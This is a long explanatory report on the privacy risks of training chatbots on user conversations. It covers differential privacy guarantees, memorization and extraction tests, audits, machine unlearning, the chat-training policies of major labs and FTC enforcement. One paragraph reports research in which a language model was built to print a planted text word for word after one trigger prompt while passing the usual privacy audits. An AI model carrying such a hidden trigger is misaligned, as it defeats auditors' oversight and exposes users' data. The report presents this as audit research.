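VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a company used the same settings for chats and the owner had mentioned the alarm code in ten sequences, the general rule would multiply epsilon by ten, giving 20. With an epsilon of 20, the model could print the code every time without breaking the guarantee.

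A single document can also take up several units. When Google prepared VaultGemma's data, it split long documents into pieces and included some documents up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. Seven copies raise epsilon to 14, which is already too high to protect a six-digit code.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of records also varies between people, so a guarantee for each record protects some users much better than others. Someone who asked a chatbot one question gets the full benefit, while the owner, who discussed the sale in twenty chats, gets almost none. The method for training on rewards in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) has the same problem, because it protects a single prompt and its protection weakens with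 each further prompt from the same person.

A company can instead treat everything one user contributed as the unit to protect. Google comes close with Gboard, its phone keyboard, where the unit is one device, so somebody who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two users. Each phone computes an update from what its owner has typed, clips it and sends only the clipped update to Google. Google's software then adds noise to the combined updates from at least 6,500 phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports epsilons between 5.1 and 9.6 for seven of these models.

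Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that the field usually considers an epsilon of 10 reasonable and 1 strong. An epsilon of 9.6 would allow about a 1.5% chance of recovering a six-digit code. That guarantee is weak for a single code, but it covers everything a person types on their phone.

Gboard's models had at most 6.4 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes tests on a model with 350 million. The researchers first capped the number of examples they kept from each user. For each batch, they then either drew random examples and added extra noise to protect all of a user's examples together, or drew random users and included every example kept from them. Drawing users worked better in most cases. With either method, the model did better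 than one trained without any of the users' data.

Their work also improves on the multiplication rule. By analysing how the training actually ran, they could prove the same user-level guarantee with far less noise than earlier calculations required. A lab may therefore be able to offer a better limit than ten times epsilon, but it has to prove that limit for its own method.

### What the protection costs

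Google ran the usual 50-token completion test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, counting a completion as memorized even if up to 10% of its text differed from the original. It found no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

The model is also much less capable. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B and 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

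*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) shows how protection and its drawbacks change when a secret occurs more than once. The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a training set, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models on it for three passes. They then gave each model the text that came just before a secret. After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B completed 16% of the secrets that occurred five times, 64% of those that occurred ten times and 95% of those that occurred twenty times.

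With an epsilon of 5, none of the four models produced a secret in 9,600 attempts, even when the secret had 50 copies. The guarantee explains only part of this result, because it covered single training examples. For 50 copies, the multiplication rule gives an epsilon of 250, which rules out nothing. The noise evidently protected the secrets better than anyone had proved it would, at least against the attacks in the study. Noor and colleagues warn that extraction may still be possible, though they observed none.

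Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed extraction in some models, but Llama still gave up every secret that had 50 copies.

The noise made the models worse at other tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2 2B's from 87% to 74%. VaultGemma, one of the four, fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing among three possible answers would achieve.

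Google's privacy guarantee for VaultGemma covers only the data that Google trained it on. When Noor and colleagues trained the model further without differential privacy, it revealed 46% of the secrets that had 50 copies. Similarly, if a company built its main model with differential privacy and later trained it on users' chats without it, the guarantee would cover the web pages used to build the model but not the chats.

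A model trained this way can make false claims about what it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. For articles on AI, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 52% for Gemma 3 1B. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training ended before anyone had written the original articles. The researchers found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones.

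They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country. Without noise, it learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The owner of an alarm code would want this result. But a company that trains a model on chats usually hopes it will learn facts too, and the training software can't distinguish secrets from other facts.

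There is no public evidence that any leading lab trains the main model behind its chatbot with differential privacy. Ganesh and Charles applied it only to the later stage of training because using it throughout might require too much extra computation. Training VaultGemma involved batches of about 530 million tokens each and required clipping every sequence's gradient separately.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all the language models in Google's Gboard keyboard that are trained on users' typing now have differential privacy guarantees. For the larger model that proofreads text, a language model trained on public data writes imitation messages, and small models trained on users' typing with differential privacy help select those most like real typing. The larger model then trains on the imitations. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, users'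 typing can affect the larger model only within the limits of the small models' guarantee.

### Why rare cases are expensive

Better methods may reduce these drawbacks, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they will not disappear entirely. The argument concerns programs that sort things, such as photographs of birds, into categories.

Most photographs show common species in ordinary poses, but there is also a long tail of rare cases, many of which appear only once in the training data. A program that has a single picture of an unusual bird can't work out its name from the other pictures, so it has to memorize the label. This is useful only if similar birds come up again. Some will, but a single example doesn't show which ones, so the program does best if it memorizes them all.

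Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong),

where τ is how often, on average, a case seen exactly once will come up in future. In one example with 50,000 training items, about 17% occur once, and each has an expected future frequency of 0.47 in 50,000. A program that doesn't memorize them makes about 7 percentage points more errors, on top of the 15% that even the best program would get wrong.

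Differential privacy with a small epsilon prevents this kind of memorization, because the program must behave almost the same with or without any one example. This mostly hurts performance on rare cases, and so harms the people they concern. For example, only one conversation in a chatbot's training data may describe an unusual reaction between two drugs, and the next patient with that reaction would benefit if the chatbot retained that information.

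The proof is a limited guide to chatbots because it concerns labels, and a model could learn about the reaction without being able to recite the conversation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data. A later paper, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), nevertheless extends the argument, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

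The alarm code is an outlier, since no other user will ever need it. A person reading the chat would see that at once, and a filter that removes codes before training might catch it too. Removing codes does not make the model worse. The owner's remark about the sale is harder to judge, because another shopkeeper might ask for advice on when to tell staff.

### What an audit can show

Suppose a lab claims an epsilon of 2 for each chat. An auditor plants 1,000 random codes in the training data, each in its own chat, and keeps another 1,000 out. After training, the auditor runs a membership test that wrongly flags 10 of the unused codes. If the claim is true, the test should flag no more than about 74 of the planted ones, apart from chance variation. If it flags 300, the guarantee does not hold, and the lab has probably made a mistake in its code or its calculations.

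If the test flags 30, the auditor has learned much less, because the guarantee may hold or the test may be too weak to expose a violation. A better test might flag 300.

The planted secrets also have to be hard to guess. If an auditor planted the month of a sale and the model output it half the time, that would still be consistent with epsilon 2, which allows up to 62%. Che and colleagues work out how unpredictable a secret must be before its extraction disproves a given epsilon.

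They also show how a dishonest developer could pass the usual audits, which measure how probable the model makes the text itself. They built a billion-weight model that prints a planted text word for word after one special prompt but otherwise treats the text normally, and the audits found nothing wrong. This requires control over the training, so someone who can only add documents to another company's training data couldn't do it.

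Even for honest models, the scores that auditors use are poor predictors of which secrets the model will output. Noor and colleagues tested three of these scores on secrets from the training data and found AUCs between 0.54 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

A similar doubt applies to Google's finding that VaultGemma had memorized nothing. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test fits the privacy guarantee but probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorized.

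Evidence for a differential privacy guarantee has to come from the mathematics and from checking that the training followed it. If the software had added noise at a tenth of the intended scale, the proof would no longer apply, but the model's answers might not show the error. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the auditing tools and the VaultGemma software components that Google has published. Outsiders can inspect those components, but to confirm a particular training run they would also need Google's records of it.

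### Secrets that several people share

A guarantee that holds for each user may still fail to protect a user's secret, because other users may repeat it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob then discusses it with Charlie. If a company deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still contain the news.

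Differential privacy limits how much difference one user's data makes, so it protects Alice about as well as leaving her messages out would, which in this case isn't very well. The same could happen to the bakery owner if the accountant asks a chatbot about tax on the sale and the estate agent uses one to draft the listing. The secret would then be in three users' data, and a user-level epsilon of 2 would become an epsilon of 6 for the secret.

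Brown and colleagues add that no fixed group size would solve this. More than 300 journalists worked on the leaked financial documents known as the Panama Papers for about a year before publishing, and the material was still secret even though it was in so many people's messages. They argue that differential privacy needs a unit defined in advance, but secrets in ordinary language have no clear boundaries. They conclude that companies should train language models only on text that people meant to be public, and perhaps adapt a model to a person's private data if only that person will use it.

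They accept that training with differential privacy is better for a user than training without it. They also note that a model may leak much less than the proven limit, which is often loose. The audit by Noor and colleagues supports this, since secrets with 50 copies stayed hidden even though the guarantee no longer covered them. But a company that relies on this has no proof that new attacks would also fail.

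In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) address this more directly by assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients, then treating everything assigned to one person as the unit of protection. Alice's guarantee would then cover every message she sent or received, including Bob's replies. To limit the noise, the company has to choose a set of emails in which nobody appears too often. Finding the largest such set is computationally very hard, but a simple method that adds emails one at a time did well in their tests.

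This works for email because each message lists the people involved, but it still misses what Bob writes to Charlie. A chatbot conversation usually lists only one user, even if that user discusses many people.

Mestre's colleagues in Copenhagen would face the same problem if a company trained on their chats. If five researchers discussed one unpublished finding from their own accounts, an epsilon of 2 per user would become 10 for the group. That would not protect a secret with only a thousand possible answers, such as which region of a database to search first. The company could treat the whole team as one unit, but it would have to add more noise or use less of the team's data. Even then, the unit would not include a collaborator at another university who asked a chatbot about the same finding.

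## What a lab can truthfully promise about training

People who use a chatbot rarely get a differential privacy guarantee. They get settings, along with terms and help pages where the company explains what it may do with their conversations. These differ between companies and often between plans for the same chatbot.

### What the companies say in late 2026

Anthropic may train on chats from its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) if the user allows it. Until 2025, its privacy policy ruled out training on what users typed or what Claude answered, unless its safety systems flagged the conversation, the user reported it or the user had opted in. In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms and gave users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because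 the company may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off.

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Google may train on a user's Gemini chats, and on the files and photos in them, while a setting called Keep Activity is on (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated 29 June 2026). The same setting also saves the chats. It was on by default for adults, according to an earlier Google page quoted by Mireshghallah and Li (2025) in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*.

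| | Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on chats | The user has allowed it | The user hasn't opted out | Keep Activity is on |
| How long it keeps an ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user picks another period; 72 hours if Keep Activity is off |
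| Private mode | No training on incognito chats | No training on temporary chats; a copy for up to 30 days | No training on temporary chats; a copy for 72 hours |
| What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down releases | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out | The last 24 hours of chats if Keep Activity is off, for up to 3 years |

OpenAI's and Google's opt-outs apply to future conversations. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who turns training off also keeps earlier chats out of future training. Anthropic's five-year retention period covers chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training, so it applies to an old chat once the user adds a question.

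Feedback is the easiest exception to trigger by accident. Suppose the bakery owner has opted out of training and clicks thumbs-down because ChatGPT got a rent calculation wrong. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, including the alarm code the owner typed an hour earlier. The 13 March 2026 version of OpenAI's page didn't mention this exception, although Mireshghallah and Li had quoted it the year before. Claude's feedback buttons also release the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. This matters to a team like Mestre's, which had connected its Slack messages and project folder.

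Other exceptions apply regardless of what the user clicks. Under Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, if safety systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Google's settings don't control whether the company turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

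People may also read some chats. OpenAI says, on a page updated around 20 October 2026, that authorized staff and contractors may open users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google has reviewers read some chats and keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Both companies advise people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

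For business customers, all three companies reverse the default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes from training chats in Claude for Work and text that other companies' software sends to Claude. OpenAI makes the same commitment on a page dated 8 January 2026, and Google has written it into its contract for Workspace, its office software. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, of 1 September 2026, states that the company has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". But an employee who clicks a feedback button may give that permission for the conversation. Google says it doesn't use such feedback to train the models behind Workspace.

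A research group may have both Team and consumer accounts. Anthropic offers verified lead scientists a Team plan for their groups, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that the consumer policy doesn't apply to Team plans. It does apply to a doctoral student in the same group who pays for a personal Pro account. If the student and the lead scientist each discussed the same unpublished enzyme with the same model, Anthropic would be free to train only on the student's conversation.

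A company that doesn't train on a chat may still store it. Anthropic had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing they sent, but since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records every exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the models the company designated on 9 November 2026, although eligible customers can temporarily go without retention.

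OpenAI is trying to avoid such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes software that checks related conversations for misuse and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. But OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for particular models and customers, and it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

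### Six promises

These terms are long, and users usually remember a short promise. The table lists six common promises, and its last column gives wordings that an imaginary lab could truthfully use if it followed the practices they describe.

| Promise | What it asserts | Evidence that could support it | What would make it false | A wording that could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on your conversations" | The company adjusted no model using anything from your chats | Records of the training data, which an outsider has checked | Training on rated chats, flagged chats or summaries of chats | "If you switch training off, we leave your chats out of training for all our models, except chats you rate and chats our safety systems flag." |
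| "We remove identifying details first" | Nobody who sees the chat can tell whose it is | Tests in which people who know the users try to recognise them | A colleague recognises you from what is left | "We detach your account and filter out names and numbers. Someone who knows you may still recognise you." |
| "The model does not store your data" | Your text left nothing in the weights | A comparison with a model that never trained on it, or a very low epsilon | The model can reproduce your text, or gives it a higher probability because of training | "The model has no searchable copy of your chat, but training on a chat changes the weights and can lead a model to repeat parts of it." |
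| "Nobody can extract it" | Every attack will fail, including future ones | Tests for known attacks; a mathematical limit for the rest | One successful attack | "On 1 December 2026 our testers made 100,000 attempts per text with these attacks and recovered none of 1,000 planted texts." |
| "We will delete it" | No copy and no effect remains | Deletion records for files; retraining for weights | Backups, reviewers' copies or models that have already trained on it | "We will delete the chat from our systems within 30 days, with the exceptions listed here, and leave it out of future training. Existing models will not change." |
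| "Training is differentially private" | One unit of data can change the model only within a stated limit | A proof, the code and records of the noise | Too little noise, or an unprotected stage that also used chats | "Every stage that used chats had a combined epsilon of 2 and delta of one in ten billion for everything from one user. This does not cover our logs." |

The true wordings are longer and less comforting. They also give an auditor something definite to check.

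### Removing names

Before training, Anthropic detaches chats from the user's email address and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets. A company that takes only these steps shouldn't call the result anonymous, because a remark such as the bakery sentence has no name or number for a filter to find.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases and is 1 for perfect answers.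 The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the information about country and gender was already in the first 5% of a history.

Place names may partly explain the result for country. The paper's introduction says that the researchers removed names of places and people, but its description of the method suggests that they only used a name detector to measure how much people disclosed. The model also relied on stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men and got the age group wrong for everyone over 45. Knowing someone's country and gender is also far from enough to identify them.

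The bakery's staff, by contrast, only have to recognise a situation they are already in, so testing whether strangers can infer a user's country gives little evidence of whether the staff could recognise their own situation.

Removing account details from a chat can also make it harder to delete. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. In that case, the company may be unable to find that user's chat.

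### Storage and extraction

Anthropic tells users that models "do not store text like a database". This is true, since nobody can look up the owner's chat in the weights as they could in a log. But a reader may wrongly conclude that a model can't repeat what it trained on, when Llama 3.1 70B can repeat about an eighth of *The Da Vinci Code*. Anthropic also says on the same page that it trains Claude not to disclose personal data that its training data may have captured, even when asked. This training would be unnecessary if models never retained such data. It makes Claude less likely to reveal the data but may leave a trace in the weights, and someone who stole the weights could look for that trace without having to get Claude to disclose it.

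Google answers a similar question from business customers, who want to know how it keeps their secrets from reaching competitors. It says that, without permission, it doesn't use a customer's prompts to train models outside that customer's organisation. This is a better answer because it concerns what goes into training. If a text never enters training, nobody has to measure its trace in the model or anticipate attacks on it.

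A company that does train on chats can test whether anyone could extract them, but even a perfect result wouldn't rule out that many are extractable. If the imaginary lab fails to extract any of its 1,000 planted texts, it can be 95% confident that the same attacks would succeed on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 texts of that kind. If it trained on ten million similar chats, up to 30,000 of them could still be extractable. The test also doesn't cover chats that are more unusual than the planted texts, or attacks that the lab didn't try.

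### What deletion reaches

By the time a user deletes a chat, it may exist as text in a log, as a second copy in a training file, and as a trace in the weights of one or more models. The lab needs a different procedure for each.

The simplest promise a lab can make is to erase the log. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days, unless it keeps the chat for legal or safety reasons. An auditor can check this by looking for the chat in the company's systems and backups.

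To leave the chat out of the next model, the company must also find and remove the copy in the training file. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training, but it admits that they remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Deleting a chat therefore helps much more if the user does it before training starts. Even a new model trained without the chat could retain some trace of it if engineers started from an old model's weights instead of random ones, or trained the new model on text the old one had written.

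Removing the chat's effect from an existing model is much harder. Training the model again from the beginning without the chat is certain to work, but it is far too expensive to do for one user. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less retraining. The company divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a text, it retrains only the model trained on that text, which takes about a twentieth of the work. But much of a chatbot's ability comes from training one large model on all the data, and 20 models trained on a twentieth of the data each would be considerably worse.

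Other methods adjust the finished model to remove a text it was trained on. Wei and colleagues tested such methods on texts planted in the *Hubble* models, and none removed the texts without also harming nearby knowledge. A company that tried to remove the owner's chat could similarly damage what its model had learned from other people about selling a shop.

A chat seen only once in training may leave a trace so weak that the company can't tell whether removal worked. The company would also have to keep the chat, or ask the user for it again, to know what to remove.

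*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, warns policymakers against expecting too much of such methods. Removing information from a model and preventing it from producing certain outputs are different goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without the owner's chat might still mention the sale, because it trained on the accountant's chat or could infer the plan from a property listing. A filter might stop the model from mentioning the sale but leave the trace in the weights.

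Differential privacy with a low epsilon, applied to all of a user's data together, makes it less necessary to delete that user's data from a trained model. But the lab has to set it up before training and can't add it when someone asks for deletion.

### What a denial of training can establish

In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic stated that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. "Claude" is the name of a series of models, and since the autumn of 2025 the company's consumer terms have allowed it to train them on chats from users who agree. The statement and the terms could both be accurate if Anthropic had collected chats but not yet trained any model on them, or if it meant only the model that searched the DNA database. Anthropic might also have excluded some chats from what it calls "transcripts", such as those it had filtered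 and separated from their accounts or those that users had rated.

If no Claude model has ever trained on a user's chat, the findings of Mestre's colleagues can't have reached the weights that way. If the statement covers only one model, they would want to know whether that model had learned from another model's outputs. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year when the dispute began, and Anthropic formed its biology group only in the spring of 2026, so chats from consumer accounts that allowed training would have had time to enter a training set. If the team used a business plan, Anthropic's commercial terms would have ruled out training on its chats by default.

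A complete denial would also have to cover material that a company derives from chats. Suppose employees see from usage statistics that many biologists are asking about reverse transcriptases, and they write 500 training exercises about them. Users' conversations have then influenced the model, even though the company hasn't trained on anyone's words. Ratings can influence it more directly, through a reward model. A software-written summary of an unpublished finding could pass on the whole idea without repeating a sentence from the chat. A company could truthfully deny training on transcripts in all these cases, and a user might still feel misled.

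Anthropic says it built a single team to work on everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. If the statement about access refers to this team, then the people who prepared Claude's biology training couldn't have copied material from users' chats. But the statement doesn't cover other teams, which might prepare chats for general training without knowing anything about enzymes.

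Records of the training data would be the best evidence. An auditor with the final training files could search them for the Copenhagen team's messages and for summaries or rewritten versions of them. The company would also have to show that the files were complete. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes that a developer give a verifier its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can then repeat parts of the training and compare the results. The method also uses a model's temporary improvement at predicting texts it has just processed. It is much better suited to detecting a large hidden dataset than a single extra chat.

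A company that destroys its training files to protect its users also destroys the best evidence that it left somebody's chats out. It could instead keep a digital fingerprint of each text, a short code that is computed from the text but can't be turned back into it. An auditor could compute the fingerprint of one of Mestre's chats and search for a match. The search would find only exact copies, so changing one word would hide a match.

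Ordinary outside audits are less specific. OpenAI reports that it has passed a SOC 2 audit, in which accountants examined its controls for security and confidentiality. Google cites several certifications in its answer to whether it trains on Workspace customers' data. An auditor could test whether software excludes accounts that have opted out, but a certificate doesn't show that anyone ran that test or searched the training data for excluded chats.

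A user could try to gather evidence independently with a canary. Suppose the owner picks a random six-digit number, types it once in a chat about an imaginary safe, and later asks a new model for the safe's code. If one exposure raised the chance of the model printing that number by 36%, the average estimated for the bakery sentence, the number would appear 1.36 times in a million answers instead of once. The owner would need about 53 million answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the number in many chats would increase the effect, but software that removes duplicates might discard the copies, and a filter for codes might remove the number.

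If a long random canary did appear, it would be strong evidence, because a model has practically no chance of guessing a particular 20-digit number. The owner would still have to repeat the test from a different account, without saved memory, web search or connected files, to be sure that the number came from the weights. A planted canary can't test earlier chats, but Mestre's team might find natural ones in them, such as a private nickname for an enzyme or the label on a sample.

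An auditor with the company's help could do much better. The auditor could open ordinary-looking accounts, opt them out of training and type in several hundred unusual invented sentences, chosen at random from a longer list. After the next model's release, the company would reveal the probability the model assigns to each sentence on the list. If the typed sentences scored higher on average than the unused ones, chats from opted-out accounts would almost certainly have entered training. The company must not know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could treat them differently.

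Failing to extract a text, by contrast, hardly supports a denial at all. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't train on a certain chat. They try an attack that recovers 1% of once-seen texts, and it fails. The probability that the company trained on the chat falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%.

Outsiders can occasionally prove that a denial is false, but they need the company's records to confirm that one is true.

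### Logs, staff, thieves and courts

Even if the company keeps every promise about training, the owner's alarm code stays in the log for weeks or years. Anyone who opens the log can read the code, whereas a model that trained on it once would almost never print it. While the log exists, it is by far a greater danger than the model.

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have neglected such dangers. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% were about either the memorization of training data or cryptography to protect chats from direct exposure. Fewer than 8% covered the other risks in their survey, such as agents that pass on private data or models that infer personal facts from harmless-looking text.

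Several of the cited examples involve complete conversations or the means of reaching them, and none required anyone to extract text from a model's weights. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, became visible through public links. Over 225,000 sets of login details for OpenAI accounts appeared for sale on criminal markets. Samsung employees pasted confidential company material into ChatGPT.

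A stolen login gives a thief both the saved chats and the memory notes. If the owner left a laptop unlocked, one of the bakery's staff could ask the chatbot what it remembered about the shop. Connected services add other ways for information to leak, because an assistant that can read the owner's email and send messages may mention the sale in the wrong message. Google warns Gemini's users that such features can share their data with third parties unexpectedly.

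A court can also overrule a company's deletion policy. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted to search that output for copies of its articles. Users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit could no longer rely on the 30-day limit for deleted chats. The order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers with zero data retention.

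Mireshghallah and Li describe this duty as indefinite, which it was when they wrote. In October 2025 Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data, effective 26 September, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved. In November she ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers have to keep the chats confidential. But Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing direct identifiers from so many conversations won't remove everything that points to their authors.

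OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days has always had an exception for legal requirements, so the court order to keep deleted chats didn't make it false. A company can still say more than "as required by law". It could tell users that a court may order it to keep deleted chats, and promise to announce any such order it is free to disclose. It could also store less to begin with, because a later court order can't cover text it never stored.

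A model may stay in use long after the log is deleted, and the company can't take back weights it has published. For an ordinary remark that appeared only once, the log is still the user's main concern. But a remark the user repeated in dozens of chats may be easier to extract from the weights than from a well-guarded log.

### When a company breaks a promise

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about their data. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company may therefore be held responsible for a literally true statement, such as "the model doesn't store your data", if reasonable users take it to mean that the model can never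 repeat their words.

In January 2024 FTC staff warned in *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* that a company may break the law if it promises not to train on customers' data and then does so, directly or through a workaround. This applies whether the promise was in the terms of service or in an advertisement. In a second post that February, staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow training on data that people had provided under stricter ones. Both posts are nonbinding staff guidance, but the FTC's founding statute bans deceptive practices.

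Anthropic's 2025 change of terms compares fairly well by the standard of the second post. The company announced the change, asked users to choose, and limited it to new and resumed chats. Someone who had relied on the old promise could keep an old conversation out of training by not resuming it.

In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of breaking its promises about deletion by keeping written transcripts of what children said to its voice assistant, Alexa, after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. A chatbot company that deleted a conversation but kept a summary of it would be in a similar position, unless it had told users about the summary.

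Everalbum, a company with a photo storage app, had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC's complaint, it kept the photos, and it had used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC could establish the broken promise from ordinary files, without examining any model weights. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. Deleting a whole model avoids the problem of removing one person's data from it. For a chatbot company, the same remedy could mean withdrawing its main product until it had trained a replacement.
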